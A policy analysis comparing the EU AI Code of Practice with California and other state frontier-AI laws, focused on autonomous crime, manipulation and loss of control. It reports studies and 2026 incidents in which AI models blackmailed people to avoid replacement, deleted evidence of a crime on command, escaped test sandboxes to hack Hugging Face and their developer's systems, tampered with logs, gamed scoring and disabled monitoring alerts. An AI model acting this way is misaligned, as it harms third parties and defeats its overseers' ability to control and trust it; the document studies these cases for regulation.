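The tax fraud doesn't fit at all, since the agent does what its user wants and would stop if told to. O'Keefe et al. use the term "AI henchmen" for agents like this, which are loyal to their users and will break the law when that serves the users' interests. A henchman might refuse to help with a clumsy fraud because the user would get caught, and then help with one that is harder to detect.

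Giving users better control of their agents doesn't solve this problem. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that users may be malicious or indifferent to other people, so an agent that reliably does what its user intends can still cause harm. The EU Code covers malicious users in its entries on weapons and cyberattacks but has no equivalent entry for fraud. A signatory would have to add large-scale fraud to its list itself, and lawlessness gives it a reason to consider doing so.

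The workshop report also describes the opposite case, in which a user gives a harmless instruction and the agent chooses a criminal way to carry it out. The user may be largely blameless, and the state laws clearly apply if nobody was supervising the agent. The EU Code could treat the agent's conduct as misalignment with human intent, but such misalignment is also only a source of risk unless it leads to a loss of control.

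### What have tests found?

In the best-known experiments on extortion, from 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies. A model could read the company's emails and discover, for example, that another AI system was going to replace it. Models sometimes responded by blackmailing someone or leaking information. In a deliberately improbable scenario, an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen, and the models often chose not to report the emergency. Nobody had told the models to do any of this, so the results are relevant to crimes that an agent commits on its own initiative. They are weak evidence of how often current models behave this way, because developers have since released several generations of models.

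*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), an experiment from January 2026, looked at obedient agents instead. Rivasseau assigned 16 models to monitor employees' messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm and instructed them to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. The messages showed an employee finding evidence of fraud, going to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writing to a colleague that he was bleeding and trapped. The chief executive told the agent that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

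Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model and classified the answers by hand. The agents followed the order in 105 of the 160 runs (66%). In 85 of those, they reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence before suppressing the evidence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted the messages, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. The other 12 models deleted messages in at least half their runs, and seven of them did so in all ten. Grok 4 complied in five runs, but in two of those it suppressed only the evidence of fraud.

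This is strong evidence that many models would help cover up a crime in this scenario, but it doesn't measure autonomous crime as the state laws define it, because destroying evidence isn't one of the crimes they list and a human was directing the agent. The behaviour is closer to what the EU Code calls lawlessness. The experiment used a single scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Ten runs are too few to establish that a model is safe, because a model that deleted the messages 20% of the time would have about an 11% chance of not deleting them in any of the ten runs.

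In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can carry out crimes once they have agreed to. They gave eight models the role of a criminal leading a team of up to four people in a text-based simulation. The 40 tasks included theft, robbery, kidnapping and sabotage, in settings such as a hospital, a ship and a vault. At each turn, the model chose an action, another model judged whether the action would work, and a third updated the simulated world. Guards and police could investigate and arrest the team.

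Four of the eight models had a median success rate above 80% per turn, counting partial successes. This rate doesn't measure how many crimes they completed, because a task could take up to 60 turns and one arrest could end it. Human players found the tasks difficult but possible. At least one player succeeded in 19 of the 40 tasks, with up to three human attempts at each. The models' most sophisticated behaviour involved deceiving people and coordinating the team, not technical skill.

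As well as this ability, Tang and colleagues measured a tendency by counting cases of "over-harm", meaning force or destruction beyond what the task required. Attacking a guard during a theft would count, because theft requires neither. They found that models often did this. This measure is more informative than a refusal rate because it shows what a model might do after someone gets past its safeguards.

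The researchers told the models that they were in a simulation, assigned them criminal goals, and relied mainly on other models to decide what would work. The simulation therefore can't show whether a model would choose to steal without instructions. There is also early evidence from outside the laboratory, where agents broke into real systems several times in 2026.

### What would a capability threshold measure?

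Under SB 53, developers describe thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This approach suits weapons because a malicious user already intends harm and uses the model for its skills. Autonomous crime depends more on what the model is inclined to do. A large fraud also takes much the same skills as ordinary finance work, such as preparing invoices, moving money and writing persuasive emails, so a threshold based only on ability would flag every competent accounting agent.

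The EU Code is better suited to this problem in principle, because it defines a tier by the level of risk and requires evaluations to draw out a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. But a developer would have to test for very low rates of misconduct. Suppose customers give an agent ten million unsupervised tasks a month and it steals in one out of 100,000, which is 100 thefts a month. The developer would need about 300,000 test runs without a theft to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than this. Ten runs without a theft would only rule out rates above roughly 26% with the same confidence.

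Even 300,000 runs would be reassuring only if they resembled real use and the model behaved as it would outside a test. A sentence in the instructions can also change a model's tendencies. Rivasseau's agents were told to put the firm's profits first, and a developer can't predict every instruction its customers will write.

A developer could first test how much a model is able to steal, because a model that can't get much money past a company's controls is unlikely to cause a billion-dollar loss. The developer could build a realistic simulated company, order the model to steal from it, and measure how much the model takes before anyone notices. If the typical amount exceeded, say, $10 million, the developer would then test separately how often the model obeys an order to steal and how often it steals unprompted when this would help with a legitimate task.

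The acceptable rates would differ for criminal requests and unprompted theft. A criminal can repeat a request, so a model that obeys only 1% of the time offers little protection. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk of unprompted theft depends more on how many tasks the model performs than on anyone's persistence, so the developer would need the much larger test.

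Spending limits and human approval for large transfers would reduce the harm in both cases. Approval by someone who actually checks the payment would also take the conduct outside the state laws' provisions on autonomous crime. In Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law*, an article about tests in which agents broke European rules, one interviewee blames companies that deploy agents without proper governance, not lawlessness in the model. The effect of these safeguards gives that objection some support.

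The objection is reasonable advice for those companies, which decide what their agents can access. But a developer can't assume that all its customers will follow that advice. The state laws cover foreseeable risks, and some customers will foreseeably give an agent access to a bank account and stop checking what it does.

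## How do the two lists apply to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Over the next two months, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. The Hugging Face break-in fits two kinds of conduct on the state list, but it did far too little damage to count as a catastrophe under those laws. The EU Code sets no minimum amount of damage, so the same event is a fairly clear example of a risk that signatories must assess. The Code's reporting rules also fit the event much better than California's do.

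### What the agents did and what harm followed

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release could hack. The tests ran in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models reached the public internet from 8 July and took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, while trying to complete their test tasks.

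The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other parts of the company's systems. They copied private test data, including a large file from a user's account. They changed one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. They also used accounts and servers belonging to customers of two other companies.

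*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

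Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and some gained administrator access on 19 July. This set off an alert, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. It later reported that its customers' data was unaffected.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They broke into real systems, and one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt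 at concealment.

### Which risks do the break-ins match?

The table leaves out the states' minimum harm for now and looks only at the type of conduct.

| Event | States: unsupervised cyberattack | States: theft | States: evading control | EU: cyber offence | EU: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents attack OpenAI's own systems | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
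| Anthropic's models enter outside systems | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on the scale | Doubtful |

The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack in any ordinary sense, and nobody was supervising it. OpenAI did have monitoring, and an alert on 27 June led staff to discover that agents were misusing an internal system. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. But no one at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so it would be hard to call the monitoring meaningful oversight of it. Staff had told the agents to hack targets inside an exercise, which isn't the same as telling them to hack another company.

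Theft is less certain because the agents copied data without removing the originals. California law can treat the unauthorised copying of a trade secret as theft, and private source code might qualify. A court would also have to decide how to treat agents that took the code to do better in a test. This matters little here because the cyberattack already fits the same route.

The agents also evaded their developer's control by leaving an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. Whether this was a loss of control under the EU Code depends on the word "reliably" in its definition. OpenAI could still shut down the research model, and stopped all use of it on 25 July. However, a company can't reliably direct agents that spend several days attacking someone else without its knowledge. The attack on OpenAI's own systems also suggests a loss of control, because the agents gained power over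 some of the infrastructure that was supposed to restrict them.

Cyber offence is the EU category that more easily covers the Hugging Face break-in. Hundreds of agents worked together, found previously unknown flaws and reached dozens of servers, so the attack was both sophisticated and reasonably large in scale. The attack on OpenAI's own systems also required skill, but it stayed largely within one company's research environment.

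The Anthropic incidents are harder to classify under both lists. A person who honestly believed that a target was part of a simulation would probably lack the intent needed for theft. This wouldn't matter for the cyberattack route, which doesn't depend on whether a human would have committed a crime. The models also may not have evaded anyone's control, because Anthropic had mistakenly given them internet access. The best argument that they did is that they continued despite signs that the targets were real.

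These incidents are good evidence that unsupervised cyberattacks belong on a list of risks. They are weaker evidence about ordinary products, since they happened during security tests. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its released products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The incidents also provide no evidence about extortion, violence or the manipulation of voters, because the developers were testing hacking.

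### What the states' floor excludes

None of the known harm comes close to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in property damage. If investigating the attack and rebuilding systems had cost Hugging Face $20 million, for example, that would be 2% of the $1 billion threshold, even if a court counted all of it as property damage.

The Hugging Face attack was therefore not a catastrophe in the legal sense, but a developer still can't leave such attacks out of its framework if worse ones are foreseeable. The agents had access to the source code of a platform that many companies use, and they changed some of that code. If a similar group of agents inserted destructive code into a product that thousands of businesses installed, the damage could plausibly exceed $1 billion in a single incident. After July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that such an incident was unforeseeable.

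A developer also can't exclude the risk on the grounds that the agents were in testing, since the state definition isn't limited to released models. If OpenAI's research model passed the 10^26 threshold, as seems likely, the state definition applied to it even though no customer would ever use it.

The EU Code leads to a similar result in fewer steps because it sets no minimum level of harm. The July events are directly relevant to whether a signatory can judge the risk acceptable, because they show that at least one developer's containment failed.

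The two lists differ more over harm that doesn't count toward the state laws' minimum threshold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that other OpenAI agents attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If an agent copied the medical records of ten million people and did nothing else, it would cause an enormous loss of privacy but no deaths or injuries, and probably not enough property loss to meet the threshold. Under the state laws, more victims wouldn't make this a catastrophe. Under the EU Code, a signatory might have to report it as serious harm to fundamental rights, which include privacy.

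### Which incidents must a developer report?

Reportable incidents are defined separately from the risks in a framework, so the attack on Hugging Face could be an example of a listed risk without being reportable. The triggers and deadlines below come from METR's summary of the texts.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from loss of control, or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls | 15 days |
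| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours |
| All three states | An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

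Most of California's triggers clearly don't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was killed or hurt and the damage was below the law's minimum. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. It adds that the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

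The trigger for deception is more open to argument than this suggests. SB 53 requires that the model deceived its developer outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and that it did so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the METR investigation, writes that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the first requirement is arguably met.

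The second condition is harder to meet. Cheating on a test might be a sign that a model would hide something much worse, but it might not. Falsifying logs while attacking a real company seems to be a stronger sign, but the statute gives no method for deciding how much the catastrophic risk has increased.

A later discovery may fit this trigger better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the attorney general's statement that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did so deceptively during everyday work rather than in an evaluation, and the behaviour also showed a greater catastrophic risk, California's emergency services office would have a strong argument that OpenAI owed it a report.

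The Hugging Face attack fits the EU Code's trigger for a serious cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. If California's deception trigger applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 23 July, though that law wasn't yet in force. OpenAI's public announcement came before all of these dates, but it doesn't replace a report to the regulator. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must analyse the root cause.

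OpenAI could object that the research model, which did most of the damage and which it never intended to sell, is outside the Code's scope. METR points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. OpenAI was selling a version of GPT-5.6 by the time it published its technical report in August. If that model was already on the market in July, the objection wouldn't exclude the whole incident.

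In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI proposed defining such an incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information" (quoted in Constantin).

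This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring any deaths or a billion-dollar loss. It wouldn't cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved. This omission is significant because an agent that can take over its developer's infrastructure may be able to disable the monitoring the amendment would require.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

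California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites two laws, but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code begins the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the same two claims.

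SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes and some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and prohibits certain false statements about catastrophic risk. But the state would have to show that the policies were part of that framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk.

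The older laws avoid that difficulty, because Bonta can show that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance without proving that it threatened 50 people or $1 billion worth of property. According to Boone, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. By contrast, SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

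The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's report gives this some support, since it acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal system on 4 July, and security tests resumed on 7 July after OpenAI made some repairs. OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

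According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint doesn't suggest that all of these were attacks on the scale of the one against Hugging Face, and it doesn't describe them in enough detail to judge their severity. The count can't be compared with Anthropic's four incidents, because the companies may be counting different things. The METR investigation can't be used to check the total, because OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

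The state learned this number through an investigation in which it subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

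*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. It concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. This dispute supports that conclusion, because a reporting rule that most of these incidents don't trigger is poorly suited to gathering that evidence.

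### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. According to Uuk's summary of a Rapporteur article, the Commission wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

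The question about risk assessment matters most for the EU list. If a company told the AI Office before July that it could reliably contain its models during tests, the incidents are a reason to revise that claim. The Commission can ask about this without first proving that any event met a reporting trigger or caused a minimum amount of harm.

The Hugging Face attack ended about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the duties already applied to OpenAI. For now, the Commission is requesting information, which isn't an accusation that either company broke the law. In an open letter that Uuk describes, some members of the European Parliament, researchers and civil society groups say AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents this year. They urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary,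 fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves.

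## How can one framework be written to satisfy both lists?

One document can satisfy both lists because neither the EU Code nor the state laws stop a developer from covering additional risks. The Code has more detailed rules about a framework's contents, so its four risks are the better starting point, with autonomous crime added as a fifth risk that the developer always assesses. Harmful manipulation is harder to place because a developer that publishes promises about it in its California framework might be fined for breaking them, so its lawyers have a reason to put those promises elsewhere.

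### What each text requires

Measure 1.1 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, lists what a signatory's framework must contain. The signatory must describe when staff will run quick checks on a model during development, which safeguards each systemic risk tier requires, and who in the company is responsible for managing the risks. It must also justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to define the tiers for the four specified systemic risks by what the model can do. It may also consider other factors, such as how often the model misbehaves, but can't define the tiers by those alone.

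SB 53 is much looser. Section 22757.12 requires developers to describe their thresholds, but it doesn't require a separate threshold for each harm route, or one that their models have yet to reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law also doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must use.

These rules fit the two unmatched risks awkwardly. The Code requires a measurable tier for manipulation, even though researchers can't yet link a shift in opinion to a level of harm. A signatory would add autonomous crime to its list itself. If tiers were unsuitable for that risk, the signatory could instead set a maximum rate of theft in tests. SB 53 refers to capabilities, so the same document should also describe a test of how much the model can steal.

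The timetables are easier to combine. Both regimes call for a review at least once a year, so one annual review can serve both. Changes between reviews have different deadlines. If a developer confirmed a new cyberattack tier on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to give the AI Office the updated framework by 8 March. If the change was material, it would also have to publish the new version and a justification in California by 31 March.

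### Four possible designs

The table compares four ways to organise the text.

| Design | Harmful manipulation | Autonomous crime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document covering every risk on either list | In the main text, which the developer publishes | In the main text, which the AI Office receives | The developer takes on the heavier duty for every risk |
| EU-based document with state additions | In the main text | In an added heading or clause | The state wording can get lost |
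| Shared core with regional annexes | In the EU annex | In the US annex | The developer may have to explain why a risk is in only one annex |
| Separate documents | In the EU document | In the US document | The documents can contradict each other |

**One document for everything** is the simplest design for the staff who follow it, since they run one set of tests and apply one set of rules before each release. For the shared risk domains, the developer would use the wider wording. The section on cyberattacks would cover attacks that people direct, as the Code requires, and crude attacks by an unsupervised agent, which fit the state laws better. The section on loss of control would include cases where a model evades its user but the developer can still shut it down.

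Most of the extra work comes from the EU Code. Once a signatory identifies autonomous crime as a systemic risk, it must put that risk through the Code's assessment process, monitor the model after release, and give independent evaluators access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards against that risk. Under SB 53 alone, a developer could choose a lighter process.

A company that has already prepared a framework for the AI Office will have less rewriting to do if it keeps that document as the base and adds the state requirements. The European material can go under SB 53's requirement that a framework describe how the developer incorporates international standards and industry best practices. A drafter who treats the state laws as secondary to the Code may omit parts of their definition, as METR's example framework illustrates.

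A developer could write one framework with a shared core and separate EU and US annexes. The core could be large, because CSIS found that the regimes it compared generally include a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and that nearly all require security measures. The core could cover these, along with CBRN, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks. The EU annex would add manipulation, the search for further risks and the forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers. The US annex would add autonomous crime and the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to California, normally every three months.

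This design is easy to update when the law changes, because an amendment in one jurisdiction usually affects only one annex. But an agent that steals from customers in Ohio can also steal from customers in Lyon, so if a signatory calls this risk foreseeable and material in a public US annex, the AI Office can ask why the EU annex omits it. The signatory would need to give a good reason, such as that older models pose the same risk.

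Writing separate EU and California documents gives the developer the most control over what it makes public, because the full EU framework goes only to the AI Office. This option also suits a company with many models between the two compute thresholds. The company could make promises about a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations in its EU document and leave them out of its California document, which has to cover only models above 10^26.

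The drawback is that the developer must keep the two documents consistent. Suppose the EU document reports that a model can run cyberattacks for days without help, while the California one describes the model's risk of autonomous cyberattack as low. Unless there is an explanation for the difference, such as strong safeguards, California's attorney general could argue that the developer had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits.

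Some companies already divide their documents in another way. Longterm Wiki's list of company policies shows that Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. This division doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic has separate documents for Europe and the United States.

### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, shows what an EU-based document with state additions might look like. The August 2025 version followed the Code. In November, METR revised it to cover SB 53 as well and marked which passages came from the Code, SB 53 or neither. METR doesn't believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and its *Published company policies* describes its example drafts as illustrative only. Pointing out their gaps is therefore more a warning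 to companies that might copy the text than a criticism of METR.

Both versions use the four EU risks as headings and always select them for assessment. The developer then chooses further risks based on factors such as whether a risk stems from advanced capabilities and whether it could have a significant impact at scale. In November, METR added the question of whether "the conduct, if committed by a human," would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

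The next table compares this wording with the state definition.

| Element of the state definition | METR's November 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Included as one factor in choosing further risks |
| Theft by false pretense | Not mentioned separately |
| No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Not part of the crime factor, though "lack of oversight" appears in another list |
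| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not included |
| Unsupervised cyberattack | Covered under cyber offence, which concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Evading the control of the developer or user | Covered under loss of control, without the reference to users |

Some of these omissions make the crime factor broader than the statute. Without the oversight condition, it also covers a theft that a person directs step by step, and without the minimum harm, it covers a theft of $500. Omitting false pretense probably makes no difference, because it is a type of theft.

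The more serious change is that crime has become only one factor to consider. A developer using METR's text could note that an agent might commit extortion, weigh this against the other factors, and decide not to select the risk. Under SB 53, however, a foreseeable and material risk of sufficiently harmful extortion is a catastrophic risk, so the developer's framework has to address it.

The sentence is also unclear out of context. In the statute, "the conduct" refers to what a model does without supervision. In METR's list, it follows factors about risk characteristics and model capabilities, so a reader can't be sure whose conduct it means. METR's footnote cites the definition in California's whistleblower chapter, but the definition that applies to frameworks is the nearly identical one in section 22757.11. METR's list of model tendencies also leaves out lawlessness, the Code's closest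 equivalent to autonomous crime.

METR doesn't suggest a tier for crime either. Its loss-of-control section has one tier for automated AI research and another for sabotage, where a model undermines security, research or monitoring inside an AI company. Neither tier covers an agent that defrauds a customer's suppliers.

Even the tier for weapons doesn't match the state definition. It applies when a model significantly increases a non-expert's chance of developing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. The state threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. METR excludes radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain. But a radiological device that contaminated a city centre could cause over $1 billion in property damage without killing anyone.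 SB 53 doesn't prescribe a threshold for each weapon, so using METR's tier wouldn't necessarily break the law, but a developer would still need to explain how it assesses the cases the tier leaves out.

For harmful manipulation, the August and November versions both quote the Code's definition and instruct the developer to define a measurable tier, but leave the tier blank. The November version adds one safeguard, monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, to a list that already included a usage policy and training the model to refuse manipulative requests. Without a tier, however, staff can't tell from the framework when these safeguards become necessary.

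The rest of the August version shows that METR had less material to draw on for manipulation than for the other three risks. It suggests ten ways to evaluate loss of control but only two studies of persuasion, and it gives example scenarios for each of those three risks but none for manipulation. A signatory that submitted the template with the tier still blank wouldn't meet Measure 4.1.

The developer could fix the treatment of crime with little new text. It could add autonomous crime to the risks it always assesses, using the state laws' wording, including the oversight condition and the minimum harm. It could also add one clause covering cyberattacks by unsupervised agents, however simple the attacks, and another covering models that evade their users. Manipulation would take more work, because the developer has to choose a number and defend it.

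### Would California enforce a promise about manipulation?

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a large developer publishes a single document as its frontier AI framework, promises in it to test the persuasiveness of every new model on 2,000 volunteers, and then releases five models without running the test. If the promise is enforceable and each release is a separate violation, the developer could owe up to $5 million.

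The developer's best defence is that the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. A distorted election isn't a catastrophic risk, so the promise about persuasion tests wouldn't be part of the framework, even though it is in the same file. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill supports this reading, as it describes the required disclosures as explanations of whether and how developers handle catastrophic risks. The developer could also argue that fining companies for breaking voluntary promises would encourage them to promise less.

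The state could reply that the penalty clause refers to the developer's "own" framework and makes no exception for sections that go beyond the legal minimum. If the developer cited the EU Code to show how it incorporates international standards, the state could add that the Code covers manipulation. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. METR describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding without distinguishing between kinds of commitment, but its description is a general summary of the law and doesn't analyse this question.

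The state's case would be stronger if the developer had broken a rule that covers all its risks. Many frameworks could include a promise to release a model only after a safety board has found every identified risk acceptable. That is a protocol for managing catastrophic risk, even though it also applies to manipulation. If the developer released a model while the board considered its manipulation risk unacceptable, it would have broken a rule that clearly belongs to its framework.

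Some tests also serve two purposes. An agent that steals by false pretense has to persuade its victims, so a developer might use the results of persuasion tests to assess the risk of autonomous fraud. It would then be hard to argue that the developer's promise to run those tests was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The developer probably has the better argument about a self-contained section on manipulation, and the state probably has the better one about a general rule for releases. The text of SB 53 doesn't settle the matter. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle it either, because the complaint's title page cites other laws.

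Under Illinois law, auditors may have to take a position sooner. From 2028, a large developer's independent auditor must explain any material deviations from the state's framework requirements. An auditor who finds that a company skipped its persuasion tests will have to decide whether to include that in the report.

An honest mistake wouldn't necessarily protect the developer. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. However, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose much less than the maximum for a minor lapse.

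### Is this a good reason for separate documents?

The strongest argument for separate documents is that a manipulation threshold will need frequent changes. Developers have little experience with such thresholds, and even better-established ones change quickly. Between August and November 2025, METR raised its tier for automated AI research from projects that take an expert eight hours to projects that take 40. A developer that put an experimental manipulation threshold in its California framework might have to publish and justify each material change within 30 days. If the threshold were in a separate EU document, the developer could revise it and explain the change to the AI Office.

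Confidentiality might also lead to more precise commitments. A company that expects a penalty for missing a target has a reason to promise only "appropriate testing". In confidence, it might give the AI Office an exact sample size and cut-off, particularly since the Code requires a measurable tier.

But separation would prevent everyone outside the company and the AI Office, including researchers, journalists and voters, from checking whether the threshold was sensible, or whether the company had quietly raised it after a model came too close to it. They might never learn what the threshold was, because the Code doesn't always require a public summary.

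Separation also protects the company less than it might expect. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state has used against OpenAI, covers misleading business statements wherever a company makes them, and SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. If the developer advertises its persuasion tests in a blog post and doesn't run them, keeping the promise out of its framework won't prevent a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

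A single document with a clearly marked EU section would deal with most of the legal risk. The developer could adapt METR's method of marking the source of each passage and state that the section on manipulation isn't part of its framework under the state laws. A court wouldn't have to accept that label, but the label would match the statutory definition. The developer should also give manipulation its own release rule instead of relying on a general promise about all identified risks.

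The sums involved don't justify much more caution than this. Even the $5 million in the example would be 1% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer. Damage to the company's reputation might matter more, but that depends on whether it broke its promise, not on which document contained the promise. Separate documents make more sense for a company with other reasons to want them, such as having many models that only the EU rules cover.

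### How the EU and California could change their lists

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would fall around July 2027. That would be a good time to decide whether autonomous crime belongs among the specified systemic risks, and whether signatories may use something other than tiers for manipulation.

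The AI Office could influence signatories' lists before then by sending them information, which they must consider when they look for further risks. Evidence that agents were stealing from customers, for example, wouldn't create a fifth mandatory risk, but a signatory that still left out autonomous crime would have to defend its decision. The AI Office couldn't remove manipulation this way, because the Code itself names it.

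The annual recommendations from California's Department of Technology could change how many companies have to reconcile two lists, but not the risks on the state list. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definitions, as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes.

A different set of annual reports is more likely to affect the list of risks. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Legislators could use these annual reports as evidence for adding a new harm route. The Office's reports may not contain much at first, since most of the 2026 break-ins probably didn't meet California's reporting triggers.

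Any such change would need a new law, and it might happen in only one state. If New York added manipulation but California and Illinois didn't, a developer would have to satisfy three lists. A document with annexes would be easier to adapt than one that combined all the definitions.

### Federal bills that would override the state laws

Congress could replace the state list altogether. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, has a definition of catastrophic risk close to California's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), it keeps the same minimum harm and covers these routes:

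- help with developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon, if that help isn't otherwise publicly available
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons would narrow one of the largest gaps between the American and European lists. The state laws don't cover the hypothetical hospital attack, because a criminal gang directed it. Under the bill, it could be a catastrophic risk if the model's code counted as a cyber weapon and the gang couldn't have got similar help from public sources. The bill would also replace California's "expert-level" test for help with weapons, but it still wouldn't cover manipulation.

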